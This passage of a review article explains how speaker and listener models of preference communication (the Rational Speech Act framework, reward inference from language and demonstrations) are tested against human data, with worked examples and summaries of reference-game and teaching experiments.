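# Testing models of how people communicate preferences: do speaker models predict what people say, and do listener models recover what they want?

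## What the models say and what a test of them must show

Models of preference communication describe mathematically how people choose words to express their preferences and how listeners infer those preferences from the words. Linguists and cognitive scientists developed them to explain why listeners understand more than a sentence literally means. Machine learning researchers adopted them because a program that books flights or orders food for someone has to find out what that person likes, and most people would rather tell it in words than write down a table of numbers.

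Suppose a woman asks an assistant to order her lunches, and tells it "I like spicy food." A speaker model gives the probability that a person with her tastes would pick that sentence over the others she could have used. A listener model turns the sentence into an estimate of her tastes. A test with real people must show whether the speaker model predicts what they say and whether the listener model recovers what they want. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) answered yes to both questions after an experiment in which people advised imaginary mushroom pickers. An earlier paper by the same team, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), addressed the same two problems using only simulations, which can show what the models' formulas imply but not whether they fit what people actually say.

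### Preferences as weights

Both checks need "what she wants" in numerical form. The usual device is a reward function, a rule that gives each option a number saying how good it is for a particular person. In this literature it is nearly always a weighted sum of the option's features:

R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here a is an option, φ(a) lists its features (1 if the option has the feature, 0 if it doesn't), and w lists the weights, the amount each feature adds to or subtracts from the option's score. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If "spicy" has weight 2 and "vegetarian" has weight −1, a spicy lamb dish scores 2 and a spicy vegetarian curry scores 1. This form can't represent someone who enjoys spice only in vegetarian dishes, unless the modeller adds a separate feature for the combination.

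The reward function is usually studied in a contextual bandit, a series of separate choices among described options. In the standard version, as *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines it, the learner sees a context, picks an action and then observes only that action's reward. Preference studies add a person who knows the rewards and can talk. Sumers and colleagues favour the bandit because it separates learning a reward function from planning a sequence of moves. The options change from round to round while the reward weights stay the same, so what the person says about one round's options can still be useful in later rounds.

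An instruction names an action to take, but its wording can also hint at what the speaker prefers. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) builds on an example in which a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The customer could have called the same flight "the expensive one", so the choice to name the airline hints that the customer cares which airline it is. A description states a preference directly, by saying how good or bad a feature is.

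### Three formulas

The machinery for drawing such hints out of words is the Rational Speech Act framework, or RSA. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, present it as a way to put numbers on intuitions about pragmatics, the part of meaning that goes beyond the literal. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, describes a decade of rapid development since. For preferences, the three formulas are:

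Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) · P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), with U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side, computed for every candidate, is divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The literal listener starts from a prior P(w), its beliefs before anyone speaks, and rules out every reward function that would make the utterance u false. The speaker scores each utterance by its usefulness U, which in the standard version is higher the more probability the literal listener would give the true reward function after hearing it. The speaker then chooses using a softmax, a rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. The parameter β sets how strongly the rule favours them. At β = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as β grows it comes to pick the highest-scoring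 utterance nearly every time. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker, weighting each reward function by how likely a speaker with that reward function would be to say u.

In the lunch order example, there are two features, spicy and vegetarian, each with weight 0 or 1. Excluding people who care for neither leaves three possible reward functions, equally likely at the start. The speaker can say "I like spicy food", "I like vegetarian food" or "I like both". With β = 1, the speaker's probabilities are proportional to the literal listener's.

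| | Spicy only, w = (1, 0) | Vegetarian only, w = (0, 1) | Both, w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "spicy" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener hears "vegetarian" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener hears "both" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker says "spicy" | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Speaker says "vegetarian" | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Speaker says "both" | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "spicy" | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
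| Pragmatic listener hears "vegetarian" | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "both" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each listener row adds up to 1, and the speaker rows add up to 1 within each column. "I like spicy food" is also true of someone who likes both, so the literal listener assigns equal probability to "spicy only" and "both". The pragmatic listener assigns 80% to "spicy only", because half the time a person who liked both would have said so.

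The 80% figure depends on several of the modeller's choices. Raising β to 3 makes it 91%. Removing "I like both" from the list of utterances lowers it to 67%, because the woman no longer passed up a better sentence. Giving the pragmatic listener a prior on which eight people in ten like both lowers it to 33%. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) acknowledge that β generally has no direct theoretical interpretation, so modellers mostly fit it to data, and that the field has no settled practice for choosing the alternative utterances. If the assistant wrongly thinks the ordering app offered the woman a "both" button, it reads too much into her answer. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot that is wrong about what the person could have said or done updates strongly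 towards the opposite of the true reward.

The usefulness term U can also be changed. Sumers and colleagues replace it with the reward the listener will earn, so the speaker cares more about what the listener does than about what the listener believes.

### Testing the speaker

A speaker test fixes the reward function and the situation and compares predicted with observed utterances. The strictest common measure is likelihood, the product of the probabilities the model gave to the utterances people used. In a made-up example, ten people like both kinds of food, and five say "both", three say "spicy" and two say "vegetarian". The model with β = 1 makes these ten answers 1.8 times as probable as guessing at random among the three utterances would. With β = 3, the model gives "both" a probability of 80%, and the same answers are only a fifth as probable as under random guessing. The two versions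 correctly rank "both" as the most common answer, but the β = 3 version has a lower likelihood because it overestimates how often people say it.

Correlation is a less strict test than likelihood. Across the three utterances, the predicted probabilities and the observed shares correlate at 0.94 for both β = 1 and β = 3, because correlation is unaffected by how far apart the predictions are as long as they rise and fall in proportion. A model can therefore have a high correlation and still do worse than chance on likelihood, which matters when a study reports only correlation.

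Experimenters can also change the situation and look for a shift in what people say. Sumers and colleagues varied the horizon, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the utterance, and checked whether speakers moved between instructions and descriptions. The baseline in such a test is "no change", which is a weak alternative. A significant shift in the predicted direction shows that people respond to a factor that matters in the model, but many other models would predict the same direction. To choose between models, researchers need to compare their likelihoods on the same data, preferably with a correction for flexibility. Scontras and colleagues recommend Bayes factors, which average a model's likelihood over all the parameter values allowed beforehand, so a model gains little from fitting well at a single setting.

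### Testing the listener

A listener test feeds people's utterances to the listener model and compares the reward function the model infers with the true one. The natural baseline is the literal listener, since the pragmatic listener's extra complexity is justified only if that model infers the reward function more accurately.

Weight distance directly compares the inferred weights with the true ones. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between them. If the woman likes spicy food and is indifferent to vegetarian food, her true weights are (1, 0). After "I like spicy food", the literal listener's average estimate is (1, 0.5) and the pragmatic listener's is (1, 0.2), so their distances are 0.5 and 0.2.

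Whether that gap matters depends on the menu. If dishes differ only in these two features, both listeners serve her perfectly, because each orders something spicy whenever it can and she doesn't mind the rest. But suppose late delivery also matters, with a weight that everyone knows to be −0.3, and the choice is between a spicy meat dish that comes on time and a spicy vegetarian dish that comes late. The literal listener scores them 1 and 1.2 and orders the late one. The pragmatic listener scores them 1 and 0.9 and orders the one that comes on time, which she prefers.

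Held-out accuracy measures this kind of success, the share of new choice situations in which the inferred reward function picks the option that is best under the true one. Lin and colleagues compute it on 1,000 random sets of three flights, where guessing would score about 33%. Accuracy counts a narrow miss and a disaster alike. Reward earned doesn't, because it adds up what the listener's choices are worth to the person. Its most useful version here is future reward, the average over all possible choice situations after one utterance:

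future reward(u, w) = Σₛ P(s) · Σₐ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

where s is a set of options and π(a | u, s) is the probability that the listener, having heard u, picks a from it. Regret is the shortfall against the best available choices, added up over rounds. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) gives the usual definition, the learner's total loss minus that of the best policy in some set. In the late-delivery case the literal listener's regret grows by 0.3 with every such order.

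These measures can disagree. An estimate of (2, 0) for the woman is at distance 1 from the truth, further than either listener above, but it ranks every dish as she does. (Doubling the weights would make a listener that picks by softmax more decisive, but wouldn't change its favourites.) A more worrying failure is a listener that scores well but has the preferences wrong. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent chooses correctly while A is available, but picks the user's least preferred option, C, when A isn't. The paper proposes a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that can't change which behaviour is best, such as overall scale, and proves that regret stays low even in unfamiliar environments when this distance is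 small. Tests that use the simpler measures should therefore cover situations the utterance wasn't about.

### Why one test does not settle the other

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a better speaker model need not make a better listener, even though the pragmatic listener is built from the speaker model. Their proof uses a small example with two equally likely reward functions, 1 and 2, and three possible utterances, x, y and z. People with reward function 1 said x twice and y once. People with reward function 2 said y twice and z four times. Two speaker models, M and N, both predict that people with reward function 1 say x two-thirds of the time and y one-third. For people with reward function 2, M predicts z two-thirds of the time and y one-third, while N predicts y two-thirds of the time and z one-third.

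M predicts what people say better than N does, with a likelihood four times as high. All of this advantage comes from z, which only people with reward function 2 say under either model, so a listener who hears z is certain of the reward function with both models. The listener is uncertain only when it hears y. It then gives the two reward functions equal probability if it uses M, but gives reward function 2 a probability of two-thirds if it uses N, and two of the three people who said y had reward function 2. The probability that the listener gives to the true reward functions of all nine speakers is 0.125 with M and 0.148 with N.

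The same result appeared in human data. When people showed a learner how to act, a model of deliberate teaching predicted their demonstrations better than a model of plain goal-seeking. But a robot that assumed deliberate teaching recovered the reward function no more often than one that didn't.

A listener model can also pass its test when the speaker model it is built on fails. If everyone who likes both foods always said "both", the lunch model's prediction of 50% would be far off, but the pragmatic listener's best guess would still be correct every time.

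None of this makes the tests unrelated. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study what happens under misspecification, a mismatch between the model of the person that a listener assumes and how the person really behaves. They measure the mismatch by KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the true probability of what people do and the model's probability for it, so it is closely tied to likelihood. Their bad news is that an arbitrarily small mismatch can produce a huge error in the inferred weights, if an adversary places it exactly on the observed actions. The good news is a bound:

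expected squared weight distance ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

The theorem holds when the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the weights, with c measuring the curvature. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a weight rises, it must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. The theorem is about demonstrated actions, and each model of speech has to be checked against the condition. Even where the theorem holds, it only bounds the error and doesn't rank models within that bound, so examples like Milli and Dragan's are still possible. A good result on the speaker test is a reason to expect a decent listener, but it doesn't replace the listener test.

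In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every person as noisily rational hurt reward inference far more than irrationality that the robot knew about. A listener can therefore learn more about what people want from an irrational speaker it models correctly than from a rational one it models wrongly.

### The answer key

Every listener measure above compares an estimate with the true w, so the experimenter has to know the true w. Most experiments ensure this by assigning w to the participant. Lin and colleagues gave each customer in their booking game a randomly drawn set of eight weights, each between −1 and 1, and asked the customer to get flights that suited those weights. With an assigned reward function like this, the experimenter can score the listener's estimate exactly.

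Assigning preferences to participants also helps the model in two other ways. The true preferences are a weighted sum because the experimenter defined them that way. And the listener can start from the correct prior, as in Lin and colleagues' study, which drew the weights uniformly and gave the model a uniform prior. This advantage can be large, since changing only the prior in the lunch example moved the answer from 80% to 33%. Lin and colleagues say that people's real preferences, with a natural prior such as a general liking for cheap flights, still need to be studied.

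When people express their own preferences, the experimenter has no known correct answer to check a listener model against. Gleave and colleagues note that comparison with a true reward function is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and that users may be unable to find their own by introspection. The experimenter has to use a stand-in, such as a reward function fitted to a large set of human data or the person's later choices, and can't tell an error in the stand-in from an error in the listener model. Not knowing the person's preferences also complicates tests of speaker models. S₁(u | w) is the probability of an utterance u given the weights w, so the experimenter has to estimate the weights before the model can predict what the person will say.

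## Earlier tests with reference games, observed choices and demonstrations (2009–2020)

Psychologists first tested the speaker and pragmatic listener formulas on reference games, in which a speaker uses a word or two to pick out one object among several. The experimenter knows which object the speaker meant, so checking the listener's answer is much easier than when the listener has to infer somebody's tastes. Psychologists also tested the same kind of reasoning without words, by having people infer preferences from observed choices or teach by demonstration.

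### Betting on a word

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) showed each participant three simple objects with overlapping colours, shapes or textures. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker says "blue". The word fits both blue objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object, so the blue square is the better guess.

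The model consists of the three RSA formulas with objects in place of reward functions and with β set to 1. The speaker formula then shrinks to a simple rule:

P(word | object) ∝ 1 / (number of objects the word fits)

For the blue circle, "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so the model speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For the blue square, both available words fit two objects, so the speaker says each half the time. A listener who hears "blue", and initially considers the two objects equally likely, therefore assigns the blue square a probability of 60%, which is 1/2 divided by the sum of 1/2 and 1/3.

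Some objects catch the eye more than others, and speakers may be more likely to talk about those. Frank and Goodman saw no way to calculate this in advance, so they measured it. They told 276 people that a speaker had used an unfamiliar word, and asked them to bet on which object it meant. The average bets measured each object's salience and served as the listener's prior. Another 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object, and 263 others bet on the object after hearing a word they knew. Each participant completed only one trial. Because the groups were separate, the prior was measured and β was preset, no part of the model was fitted to the listeners' answers.

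The speakers' average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 and the listeners' at 0.99. Salience alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19. The 0.99 partly reflects easy cases. If the word is "green" and only one object is green, any model that includes the word's meaning will pick the right object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation fell to 0.87, which is still high. But Frank and Goodman didn't report how well a literal listener with the same measured prior would have done.

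### The literal baseline catches up

Nine years later, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) ran that comparison in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. Their baseline combines the word's literal meaning with salience and has no speaker model. They also re-examined the original scenes and found that only about 17% of the trials were puzzles of the blue-square kind, in which thinking about the speaker can single out an object. In about a third of the trials the word identified the object by itself, and in about 40% no reasoning could have helped. More recently, Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, counted one blue-square puzzle in every twelve trials.

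Their first experiment had 3,374 participants and 24 kinds of scene. The pragmatic listener's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.87, down from 0.99 in the original study, while the literal baseline's correlated at 0.89. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.52 for the pragmatic listener and 0.61 for the baseline. On the eight kinds of scene where the two models disagree, they were 0.69 and 0.84. The baseline's advantage was statistically significant in all three comparisons.

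The puzzles used a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Listeners chose the blue boot 49% of the time after "blue" and 46% of the time after "boot", about what they would have done by guessing between the two matching objects. In a second experiment, listeners did better with colour words (64%) but not with shape words (45%). The third experiment added a story, meant to make people care, in which the listener had to help disarm a supervillain's bomb. Participants rated this version as more engaging (88 out of 100 instead of 81), and 61% of them solved the puzzle with colour words, but only 37% did with shape words. Across all the scenes in this last experiment, the baseline correlated with choices at 0.81 and the pragmatic listener at 0.80.

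In one-word games that people play once, a literal baseline fits listeners about as well as the pragmatic model. The pragmatic model fit clearly better only for colour words in the second experiment (0.40 against 0.26), and it fit worse for shape words in that experiment.

Much of the pragmatic model's good overall fit comes from a different kind of scene. When the objects were two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, a speaker who wanted the mitt could have said "mitt", so a listener who heard "blue" should have chosen a boot. Between 73% and 79% of listeners chose the mitt anyway, apparently because it stood out. The pragmatic model predicts this choice only because its salience prior outweighs its speaker model. When Sikos and colleagues removed the salience prior, the model's predictions for such scenes in the third experiment correlated with people's choices at −0.96 for colour words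 and −0.99 for shape words.

The speaker half of the theory did better in these tests. Speakers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.93, and when one word was more informative, they used it 97% of the time if it was a shape word and 89% if it was a colour word. The model correctly predicted which word people would prefer but badly underestimated how strongly they would prefer it, an error the correlation doesn't show. With β = 1 and three objects, the formula never gives the better of two true words more than 75%. The model also missed a preference for nouns, since speakers chose the shape word 70% of the time when the two words were equally informative.

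Van Gompel, van Deemter and Krahmer had already questioned whether usefulness guides the choice of words at all. They compared Frank and Goodman's model with a model of speakers who mention more properties than they need. A game that allows only one word can't settle the question, because players can't mention a second property, as in "the blue circle".

### Human listeners are not the standard for recovery

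For anyone who wants to recover preferences, the human listeners' poor showing matters less than it seems. Sikos and colleagues' speaker data make it possible to work out how well a listener could have done. People who had to pick out the blue boot said "blue" 32% of the time, and people who had to pick out the blue mitt said it 6% of the time. A listener who knew those rates, and thought each object equally likely to be the target, would be 84% sure of the boot after hearing "blue". The same calculation for "boot" gives 87%. Real listeners hovered around 50%. (It also deepens the puzzle about colour words, because the speakers' liking for nouns makes the two inferences about equally strong.)

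The speakers put information into their words that most listeners didn't use. This counts against the pragmatic listener as a description of how people listen in such games, but not against a machine that uses it to work out what somebody meant. If anything, it suggests that such a machine could do better than a human listener. Reference-game studies mostly test whether the model listener interprets words as people do, whereas the listener test for preferences is whether the model correctly infers what the speaker wants.

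### Tuning the model

Qing and Franke (2015) had already compared a family of reference-game models. They used only blue-square puzzles and had people choose an object instead of betting. *Bayesian data analysis*, a tutorial by Franke, gives the full counts, which show how much the models' predictions depend on two settings, the prior and β. In the salience task, 139 of 240 people picked the green square, 71 the blue circle and 30 the blue square, so the blue square, which pragmatic reasoning favours, was also the least conspicuous object. The table compares what the formulas predict from those counts with what listeners chose.

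| Share choosing the blue square | After "blue" | After "square" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, equal prior | 50% | 50% |
| Literal listener, salience prior | 30% | 18% |
| Pragmatic listener, equal prior, β = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Pragmatic listener, salience prior, β = 1 | 39% | 24% |
| Pragmatic listener, salience prior, β = 2 | 51% | 35% |
| People | 64% | 35% |

Looking only at "blue", the pragmatic listener with an equal prior seems excellent. For "square" it is far off. The model that Frank and Goodman tested, with the salience prior and β = 1, beats the literal listener with the same prior on both words. Yet by likelihood it does worse than the literal listener with an equal prior, which just guesses between the two objects that fit: guessing makes the 359 choices over 100,000 times as probable. Raising β to 2 turns this round, and the pragmatic listener then makes the choices about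 20,000 times as probable as guessing does. (This β was picked with the data in view, so the comparison flatters it somewhat.)

According to Linglib, a library that formalises linguistic studies in the proof language Lean, Qing and Franke strongly rejected β = 1. The speakers' choices are also evidence against it. For the blue circle, 135 of 144 speakers said "circle", and for the green square, 119 of 144 said "green", whereas β = 1 predicts two-thirds in both cases. Sikos and colleagues kept β at 1 and argued that a pragmatic listener that does worse than the baseline at that value would also do worse at any higher value. That follows only if the listener model's fit has a single peak as β rises.

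Qing and Franke also tested the role of salience separately in speaker and listener models. The best listener models included it, but the best speaker models did not, which means people chose words as if the listener considered all objects equally likely. In Franke's tutorial, a model that puts the salience prior into the literal listener that the speaker imagines fails to reproduce the data it was fitted to, and switching that prior back to equal probabilities fixes the problem. Further experiments in *Biases and labeling in iterative pragmatic reasoning* again found a strong role for salience. Qing and Franke also varied whether speakers aim at the listener's beliefs or at the listener's choice, but simulations by Sumers and colleagues later showed that reference games can't distinguish between these goals.

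When people communicate preferences, the listener's beliefs about what people usually like play the role that salience plays in reference games. If the findings from reference games carry over, speakers may not take those beliefs into account when they choose their words, and a listener model that assumes they do would be misspecified.

### Listeners who reason to different depths

When people average 57% on a puzzle, everyone may lean slightly towards the right answer, or a few people may solve it while the rest guess. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) compared these two possibilities and found that a model that allowed for differences between people predicted the data better, especially for listeners.

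They also used an easier kind of puzzle. Suppose both players know that the speaker can't say "square". A speaker who means a red square can then only say "red", while one who means a red triangle could also say "triangle". A listener who hears "red" can infer that the square is more likely by imagining a speaker who picks any true word at random, because such a speaker says "red" every time for the square and half the time for the triangle. In the harder puzzle, like the one with the blue square, the listener has to imagine a speaker who is trying to be informative.

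As Duff and colleagues recount, Franke and Degen's 51 listeners chose the right object in 77% of the easy puzzles and 57% of the hard ones. The fitted model classed about 30% of people as purely literal, 56% as able to solve only the easy puzzles and 14% as able to solve both kinds. A later study by Mayn and Demberg, with 254 people, found shares of roughly 34%, 26% and 40% for the same three groups. Even by the higher estimate, fewer than half of people listen the way the standard pragmatic listener does. In a 2016 follow-up to the original study, Frank and colleagues had also found that performance on the hard puzzles was close to chance in short sessions.

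Duff and colleagues propose that listeners start with a simple strategy and move to a more demanding one when experience gives them a reason to. They therefore don't conclude that people lack the ability. Their simulation of this learning process reproduced the known patterns, and in a preregistered experiment, people who persisted longer in looking for a solution also did better at the game. This would explain why scores tend to rise over repeated rounds, and why a single online trial with a stranger is a poor way to detect the more demanding strategy. Sikos and colleagues make a similar suggestion about effort, although their bomb story did little to increase it.

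### Preferences from choices

*Bayesian inference in dialogue*, by Achimova, Eisemann and Butz, used a reference game to test how people infer preferences. Participants watched a listener respond to a possibly ambiguous word by choosing an object, and had to infer which preferences explained the choice. For example, if I ask you for "the blue one" and there are two, I may learn something about your preferences from the one you take.

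A separate line of experiments tests inference from choices alone. The theory, inverse decision-making, has the same structure as the pragmatic listener. It takes a formula for how a person with given preferences chooses, commonly a softmax over the options' rewards, and inverts it with Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. Suppose an observer thinks spice is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 to a woman, plain dishes are worth 0, and she chooses with β = 1. If she takes a spicy dish over one plain dish, the probability that she values spice rises from 50% to 64%. If she takes it over three different plain dishes, the probability rises to 74%, because she turned down more options. If there is one plain dish but the spicy dish also has chicken, which she is equally likely to value at 0 or 2, the probability rises only to 57%, because she may have chosen the dish for the chicken.

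Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people draw such graded conclusions. Participants saw 47 choices that others had made and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a preference for one particular item. The model's predictions agreed with the participants' inferences. A second experiment replicated and extended a 1974 study by Newtson. The same three psychologists had complained in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* that existing data sets lacked the resolution for a thorough test, so they used a large set of choices. A ranking of 47 choices can contradict a model's predictions in many more ways than a test of whether people notice a preference at all.

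But a ranking tests only order, so a model could put all 47 choices in the right sequence and still be far too confident about every one. Correlation has the same weakness. The study also again compared the model with what people inferred, so it supports inverse decision-making as an account of how observers think but doesn't show how often those observers, or the model, would be right about a real person's tastes.

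### Showing and doing

People choosing lunch usually aren't trying to communicate anything, but people may act differently when they know a newcomer is watching. Someone crossing an office to fetch coffee takes the shortest way. If they wanted to show a new colleague that the carpet is fine to walk on but the freshly mopped tiles are not, they might step on the carpet on purpose and make an obvious detour around the tiles.

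In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration and tested it in two experiments. When people meant to teach, they systematically changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. These changes also helped standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which infer a reward function from behaviour and assume the person is simply pursuing the goal. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare such demonstrations to language. A pause, a repetition or an exaggeration carries meaning, they argue, because both sides understand that the act is also a message.

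If deliberate demonstrations help even a learner that doesn't know it is being taught, a designer may wonder whether to build in that knowledge. Milli and Dragan considered the four pairings of a literal or pedagogic human with a literal or pedagogic robot. A literal human just pursues the objective, and a literal robot assumes that the human does so. A pedagogic human chooses the behaviour that will best teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is doing this.

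A made-up example shows how the pairings differ. A robot watches someone pick one dish and must guess whether she loves spice or vegetables, which are equally likely. The menu has a spicy vegetable curry, two spicy meat dishes and a mild vegetable soup. If she is choosing only what she wants to eat, a spice lover takes the curry half the time and each meat dish a quarter of the time, while a vegetable lover takes the curry 40% of the time and the soup 60%. The literal robot therefore takes the curry as evidence that she loves spice.

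If the same people teach instead, they pick each dish in proportion to the probability that the literal robot would then give to their true taste. The meat dishes and the soup each clearly signal one taste, so both groups choose them more often. The spice lover has two such dishes to switch to, so their share of curry choices falls to 22%, while the vegetable lover's falls only to 31%. The pedagogic robot accounts for this difference and treats choosing the curry as evidence that the person prefers vegetables.

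| Share of correct guesses | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 75% |
| Pedagogic human | 85% | 89% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot with a literal human always does worse than the literal robot with a pedagogic human (or at best equally well), here 75% against 85%. Human and robot share one payoff, and the argument compares three of the pairings:

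(pedagogic human, literal robot) ≥ (literal human, literal robot) ≥ (literal human, pedagogic robot)

The first step holds because the pedagogic human chooses her behaviour to suit the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a human who ignores the robot. Ho and colleagues observed this step in people when they found that ordinary algorithms learn better from showing. The second step holds because the literal robot makes the best possible use of a literal human's behaviour, so no other robot can do better with a literal human.

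The two mismatches in the theorem involve different people, however, and a designer can't choose the person. For a given person, the matching robot is always at least as good. In the example, the pedagogic robot does 4 points better than the literal robot with someone who teaches and 5 points worse with someone who doesn't. The proof does give a designer a guarantee about the worst case. The literal robot's worst result is 80%, with a literal human, and the pedagogic robot isn't guaranteed to do that well. A designer who is confident that people are teaching, and knows how they teach, still has reason to build the pedagogic robot.

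Milli and Dragan think the pedagogic robot had no advantage on real people's demonstrations because people don't behave quite as the pedagogic model predicts. The lunch menu example gives an idea of how small a gap can remove the advantage. If half of all diners teach as the model says and half just choose the lunch they want, 36% of spice lovers and 35% of vegetable lovers take the curry, so the literal robot's reading is still slightly better.

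### How a wrong model of the person spreads

People depart from a robot's assumptions not only when they teach, but also when they hold false beliefs, plan poorly or make choices that are inconsistent over time, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman note. For example, a man may walk to a noodle bar because he wants noodles and doesn't know it is closed that day. A robot that assumes he knew has to explain the walk some other way, and may infer a preference he doesn't have.

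In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, a wrong assumption about the person did more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a shortsighted person moves around a grid with one reward near the bottom and another further off at the top. She looks at most four steps ahead, so she goes to the bottom without considering the top reward. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational, with full foresight, infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, since otherwise she would have made the longer trip. More examples of the same behaviour would only make the robot more confident in this mistaken inference.

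The same can happen with language. A speaker who is thinking only about today's menu may say "get me the curry", and a listener model that assumes she was choosing her words for a month of lunches will infer too much from it. One remedy is for the listener to infer the uncertain part of the speaker model too, as Sumers and colleagues' listener did with the horizon, or how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

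It was an open question whether better models of people reliably lead to better inferences until Hong and colleagues proved both their warning and their bound. They also tested the theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data. Their assumptions matter in practice because it is hard to tell from the average size of a modelling error where the error occurs. In the lunch example, the two robots agree about three of the four dishes, and all of the difference in their scores comes from the curry.

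### Why descriptions needed their own tests

In a reference game, what a speaker says is useful only for the current scene, as when "blue" picks out one square on the screen. A statement like "I like spicy food" is worth saying largely because it can help the listener choose from menus the speaker hasn't seen yet. None of the games or demonstrations above had speakers choose between helping with the present decision and helping with later ones, so they couldn't be used to study how people weigh the two.

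The speakers in reference games also used a vocabulary that the experimenters had chosen, often just two words for each object. The model needs the full list of things a speaker could have said, and nobody has that list when people describe their tastes freely. Listeners' answers were also simpler, because each one was either right or wrong. An estimate of someone's preferences can be partly right. For example, it can be correct about whether a person likes spice, wrong about how strongly, and missing any information about vegetables.

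Results about demonstrations only partly carry over to words. Actions have a natural literal reading, which is that people tend to do what gets them what they want. Saying a sentence brings the speaker no direct reward, so the modeller has to invent a literal human, such as someone who picks a true sentence at random. In the earlier lunch example with three sentences, a person who likes both kinds of food would then say "I like spicy food" a third of the time, and a person who likes only spicy food would always say it. A listener that responds optimally to this speaker gives "spicy only" a probability of 75% after hearing that sentence. The standard literal listener gives it 50%, because it considers only whether the sentence is true. The second step of Milli and Dragan's proof therefore fails for the standard literal listener, so the proof can't show that this listener is the safe choice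 when people talk.

By 2020 there was some direct evidence that language and demonstration work differently. *Show or Tell?* describes a cooperative game in which the teacher and the learner didn't always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

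## Free-form teaching between people and artificial learners (2020–2021)

The speaker formula requires a complete list of the things a speaker could have said, so it doesn't fit a teacher who may type anything. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by not using the formula. They let people teach each other in their own words, built programs that turn such messages into feature weights, and then had new people teach the programs.

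### The teaching game

The first experiment paired 208 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, into 104 teams. One player, the learner, steered a robot with the arrow keys to collect coloured shapes. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner saw only its colour and shape. The teacher also saw the points but couldn't move anything. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one of four corners that each held five objects. The teacher could then write for as long as they liked. Both players got the same bonus, which depended on the learner's score, so the teacher had a reason to help.

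Each teacher had an assigned reward function. Colour determined whether an object was good or bad, and shape determined by how much. For one teacher, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles only 1 to 3. The three colours can be assigned to their roles in six ways, and so can the three shapes, which makes 36 reward functions. To represent these functions, a weighted sum needs a weight for each combination of colour and shape, such as "pink square". Separate weights for colours and shapes aren't enough, because being square adds points to an object of a good colour and subtracts points from one of a bad colour.

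A text classifier sorted the messages into three categories taken from educational research. Evaluative feedback praises or criticises what the learner just did ("Not a good move"). Imperative feedback names something the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"). Descriptive feedback identifies which features are good or bad ("I think Yellow is bad"). Of the 1,040 rounds, 63% contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative, and some contained more than one form. These shares are approximate because the classifier made some mistakes (its weighted F1 score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

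Teachers mostly described the objects in early rounds and moved to praise as the learner improved. Learners did badly on the sixth level, and teachers shifted back toward describing the objects. Both players saw the score after every round, so "good job" can't have given a human learner much new information.

### From a message to weights

The simplest of the programs starts by measuring a message's sentiment with VADER, a ready-made tool designed for social media posts. VADER's score runs from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies it by 30. The classifier then decides which form of feedback the message is, and this determines which features the sentiment is about:

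- for evaluative feedback, the features of the objects the learner just collected
- for imperative feedback, the features of the objects in the corner the teacher mentioned
- for descriptive feedback, the features named in the message, which the program finds by matching words such as "pink", "magenta" and "violet"

The program writes these features as a list f, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, and assumes that

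sentiment = f · w + noise

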